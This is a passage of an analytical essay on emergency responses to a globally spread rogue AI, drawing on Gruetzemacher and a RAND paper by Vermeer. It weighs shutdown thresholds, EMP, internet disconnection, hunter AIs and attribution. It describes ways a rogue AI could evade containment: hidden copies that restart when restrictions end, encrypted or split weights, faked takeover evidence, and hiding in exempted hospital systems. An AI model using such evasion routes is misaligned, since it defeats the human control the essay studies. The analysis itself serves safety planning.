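The earlier formula compares an action with doing nothing. When a milder response is available, the stronger one has to justify the extra harm it does. As before, D is the damage the AI would do if nobody stopped it, s is the share a response prevents, and K is the harm the response always does. With the milder response marked 1 and the stronger one marked 2, escalation is worthwhile if

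p > (K₂ − K₁) / ((s₂ − s₁) · D)

The next table uses a value of 1,000 units for D. The last column shows how many times more likely the further evidence must be if the alarm is real than if it is false, assuming that one in 10,000 initial alarms is real.

| Response | Harm it does | Damage it prevents | Probability needed to choose it over the step below | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
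| Class 0 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.05% | 5 times |
| Class 1 | 20 | 50% | 6.6% | 710 times |
| Class 2 | 300 | 90% | 70% | 23,000 times |

Compared with doing nothing, Class 2 would be worthwhile even if the alarm had only a 33% chance of being right. Leaders who forgot the milder options would therefore shut down the power far too early. If Class 1 prevented 80% of the damage instead of 50%, Class 2 would never be worth its extra harm, even if the alarm were certain to be right.

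An unexplained transfer of model weights could be enough to justify isolating one data center. Shutting down a cloud region should probably require matching reports from several companies that use different detectors. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher calls for "extremely high-confidence verification" and approval at the highest political level, but doesn't include methods of verification in the scheme. The paper argues that a response should still work when detection and verification work poorly, and that catastrophic incidents may be easier to recognize than small ones. The first argument is reasonable for mild, reversible measures, but not for a shutdown that could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

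Gruetzemacher concedes that such verification may not arrive quickly, and suggests that shutdown may have to be the default if nobody can reach the people in charge of infrastructure. But losing contact with them is weak evidence that an AI is responsible, because an ordinary cyberattack or a severe solar storm could also cut them off. An automatic shutdown would then make a bad situation much worse.

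The measures may also have to last a long time. A contained AI could have hidden copies of itself on home computers, with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI once the restrictions end. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a separate step, threat neutralization, between containing the AI and returning to normal. The surest way to neutralize the threat would be to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the infrastructure. Microsoft's automatic isolation of a computer expires by itself, but if these restrictions had a set expiry time, the AI would know how long to wait.

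### Electromagnetic pulse

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research institute RAND, examines three extreme responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer chose measures that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone.

One is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon that explodes above the atmosphere releases gamma rays, which knock electrons loose from air molecules below. Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and they give off an intense radio pulse that can burn out electronics. A slower pulse then drives currents through long power lines and can wreck transformers.

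The pulse from an explosion at a height of 400 kilometers can reach the ground up to about 2,200 kilometers away, covering an area of 15 million square kilometers. Earth has about 149 million square kilometers of land, so covering all of it would take at least ten explosions, even if the areas didn't overlap or include any sea. The real number would be higher because the pulse weakens toward the edge.

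The effect of an electromagnetic pulse on any particular machine is hard to predict. In July 1962, an American test called Starfish Prime exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb 400 kilometers above the Pacific. The pulse put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometers away, but most of the islands' lights stayed on. Modern chips are more delicate, but an owner can shield a data center, and a copy of the AI on an unplugged drive might survive.

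The pulse would affect every bystander within its reach, because hospitals, water pumps and refrigerated food depend on the equipment it damages. Starfish Prime's radiation also disabled several satellites. Other nuclear powers could mistake the launches for an attack on them. This option would cause enormous harm and still leave a real chance that the AI survives.

### Shutting down the internet

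A second option is to cut the connections through which the AI spreads and coordinates its copies. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If a network withdraws its announcements, outside traffic can no longer reach it. Governments could order operators to do this, interfere with the protocol themselves, or cut cables.

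In January 2011 Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country's networks went offline within about half an hour. But Egypt had only a few large providers, all under one government. In a summary of Vermeer's paper, 112.ua says that the number of cables and the internet's built-in redundancy could make a global disconnection practically impossible.

Gruetzemacher agrees that a complete shutdown would be very difficult but argues that a partial one could still disrupt the AI, although it would probably continue to spread. Copies already on a computer could also keep running without a connection.

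The shutdown would interrupt payments, deliveries and medical services, and the people fighting the AI would lose their means of communication. Facebook had a similar problem in October 2021, when it accidentally withdrew its own network's routes. It went offline for about six hours, partly because its engineers had lost the remote access and internal tools they needed to repair the fault.

### AI tools against a rogue AI

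The third option is to release specialized AI, of which Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread quickly through computers and use up the processing power and memory that the rogue AI needs, which could starve it or make it reveal itself. A hunter/killer AI would look for copies of the rogue system and destroy them.

Digital vermin and defensive AI are both hypothetical. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer was unsure that digital vermin could compete with a rogue AI. 112.ua adds that a rogue AI might turn a defensive AI to its own advantage. Gruetzemacher thinks both tools are better suited to removing a rogue AI after it has been contained than to containing it, because they don't immediately cut off the power, computers or networks the rogue AI depends on.

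Digital vermin would harm bystanders by design, because they work by using up the computing capacity a rogue AI needs. If the rogue AI needs only 2% of a computer's capacity, the vermin must occupy more than 98% to stop it, which leaves almost nothing for the computer's owner. The vermin could yield capacity to the owner's programs, but the rogue AI would then try to pass itself off as one of those programs.

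Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that Vermeer's paper found that none of the three options is a reliable or effective answer to a global crisis, and that each has major uncertainties and could cause catastrophic collateral damage. The hunter is still the most interesting option for limiting collateral harm, because it is the only one that tries to distinguish the AI from everything around it.

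### Could a hunting tool carry a collateral limit?

A defensive AI would first have to recognize the copies. Suppose a rogue AI has copied itself to 10,000 of a billion computers, and the defensive AI finds 99.9% of the copies but flags one uninfected computer in 100,000. It would remove 9,990 copies and damage about 10,000 uninfected computers. Ten copies would survive, and one might be enough for the rogue AI to spread again. A second search could find most of those ten, but if its errors were independent of the first search's, it would damage about 10,000 more uninfected computers.

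Searching for an exact match to the model's weights would produce far fewer accidental matches, but a rogue AI could evade the search by encrypting its weights, altering them slightly or splitting them among several machines. An exact match could also be misleading, because if the rogue AI began as a model that anyone can download, thousands of companies might be running the same weights legitimately. The defensive AI would also need to know who started each copy and what instructions it had, and that information may not be on the machine.

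Another question is what the hunter may do to other people's computers. The FBI had court approval for its malware removals, but an American court can't give the same permission for computers in Brazil or Japan, and the hunter may not know where a computer is until after entering it. A cautious limit would let the hunter search for copies, report them, and briefly pause a suspicious program, but not delete anything without approval from the owner or a court. It could also bar the hunter from hospital and power-grid equipment, though that would make such equipment a good hiding place for the rogue AI.

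The designers would also need a way to recall the hunter. The Welchia worm of 2003 had an expiry date, but it disrupted networks before that date. A better method is a short lease, under which each copy of the hunter deletes itself unless it regularly receives a signed renewal. Even that may be too slow if the hunter spreads by copying itself. With a one-hour lease and a population that doubles every ten minutes, 1,000 copies could become 64,000 before the last lease ran out. A ban on self-copying would prevent this, but the hunter would then spread more slowly than the AI it was chasing. Leases would also let the rogue AI disable the hunter by blocking renewals, and an internet shutdown would have the same effect.

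It is also unclear who would be responsible for mistakes, because the government might authorize the hunter, one company might build it and another might run it. American law bars many lawsuits over federal officials' policy decisions, so the owner of a wrongly erased computer might get nothing. A government could promise compensation in advance. It could also keep a record of the hunter's every action, so that owners could at least find out what had happened.

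A hunter with all these restrictions would look a lot like antivirus software. Since 2005, Microsoft has distributed a malware removal tool with Windows updates to computers whose owners accept them. The DigiCert case shows that software with the owner's permission can still delete the wrong thing, but its maker can send a correction. This kind of hunter could operate under a limit on collateral effects, but it couldn't reach machines whose owners refused it or whose software the rogue already controlled. Gruetzemacher expects an effective hunter/killer to need about as much freedom as the rogue AI, and that much freedom would rule out every limit described here.

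### Why attribution comes first

Before choosing any of these measures, a government would need to know what was attacking it. RAND ran an exercise on this problem four times, with participants playing senior US officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

The participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. If China had launched the attack, the United States might want to retaliate against Chinese networks. If a rogue AI had launched it, the United States would need China's help to shut down the copies running there. Retaliating against China by mistake would harm bystanders and make an enemy of a country whose help the United States needed to contain the AI. If China was the attacker, asking it for help could reveal American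 defenses.

The first signs of an attack may fit several explanations. Criminals and states already use AI agents to break into networks, so evidence that an AI carried out the attack doesn't show that the AI acted on its own. Under the American guidance, whether an attack counts as a control incident depends on whether anyone instructed the agent, and a victim usually can't see the instructions.

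Many participants in the exercise thought that current capabilities would be inadequate. If the attack came from a rogue AI, they said, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far. Their priorities were faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan made before the crisis. Four runs of one scenario can't show how officials would behave in a real attack, and the scenario determined how far the AI had spread. But the exercise suggests that faster attribution could prevent more collateral harm than a more powerful response.

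### Accepting catastrophic harm

Gruetzemacher would permit a Class 2 shutdown to prevent human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The main argument is that survivors can rebuild after even a terrible blackout, whereas extinction is permanent. Waiting is also dangerous because the AI may become too entrenched to stop.

A simple calculation shows how strong the argument is. Suppose a rogue AI would kill all N people on Earth, and a shutdown would kill K people but stop the AI with probability s. If the AI is real and the shutdown fails, everyone dies anyway. A shutdown then reduces the expected number of deaths when

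p > K / (s · N + (1 − s) · K)

With a world population of 8.3 billion, this gives the following thresholds.

| Deaths from the shutdown | Chance that it stops the AI | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 50% | 2.4% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 50% | 65% |
| 1 billion | 10% | 58% |

So even a shutdown that killed a billion people could be justified without certainty, if no milder measure would work. But nobody knows any of these numbers well. Vermeer's findings give little reason to assume a 50% chance of success, and at 10% the threshold more than doubles.

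Some people would also count the future generations that extinction would prevent. If extinction meant the loss of a trillion lives, the threshold for a shutdown that kills a billion people would fall from 22% to 0.2%. Leaders who acted at that threshold would be wrong up to 499 times out of 500, and eight false alarms, at a billion deaths each, would leave almost nobody alive. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the shutdown itself permanently ruins civilization, which anyone who gives great weight to future generations has to count too.

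False alarms are a serious objection because an attacker could cause them deliberately. In a test, Enriquez tricked Microsoft's defender into disabling every account on a small network. A hostile government, or the rogue AI itself, could similarly fake evidence of a larger takeover to make countries shut down their own power. Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false positive would do so much harm, but says breakers with extreme thresholds might be useful if people had lost the ability to respond. Nobody could test such a breaker under real conditions, and it would operate when people were least able to correct it.

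Besides killing people, a mistaken shutdown would be hard to undo. Many power plants need electricity to restart, and replacing a large transformer can take more than a year. With communications down, the officials who ordered the shutdown might not learn that the alarm was false. The legal rule of proportionality offers limited help because it sets no numerical limit on the harm a worldwide blackout may cause.

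Gruetzemacher also argues that credible containment measures could deter an AI from attempting a takeover by making it less sure of success. This assumes the AI expects to do better by waiting. The paper notes elsewhere that an AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. The threat of a shutdown could also lead an AI to hide on home computers before doing anything noticeable.

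The more practical proposal is to reduce the harm of a shutdown. Gruetzemacher recommends more resilient food and medicine supplies and backup power. If preparation cut the deaths from a shutdown from 1 billion to 100 million, the threshold in the table would fall from 22% to 2.4%, so leaders could act earlier. They might then order more shutdowns on false alarms, which would offset some of the benefit. But food stores and hospital generators would also save lives in an ordinary blackout, and nobody has to identify a rogue AI before building them.
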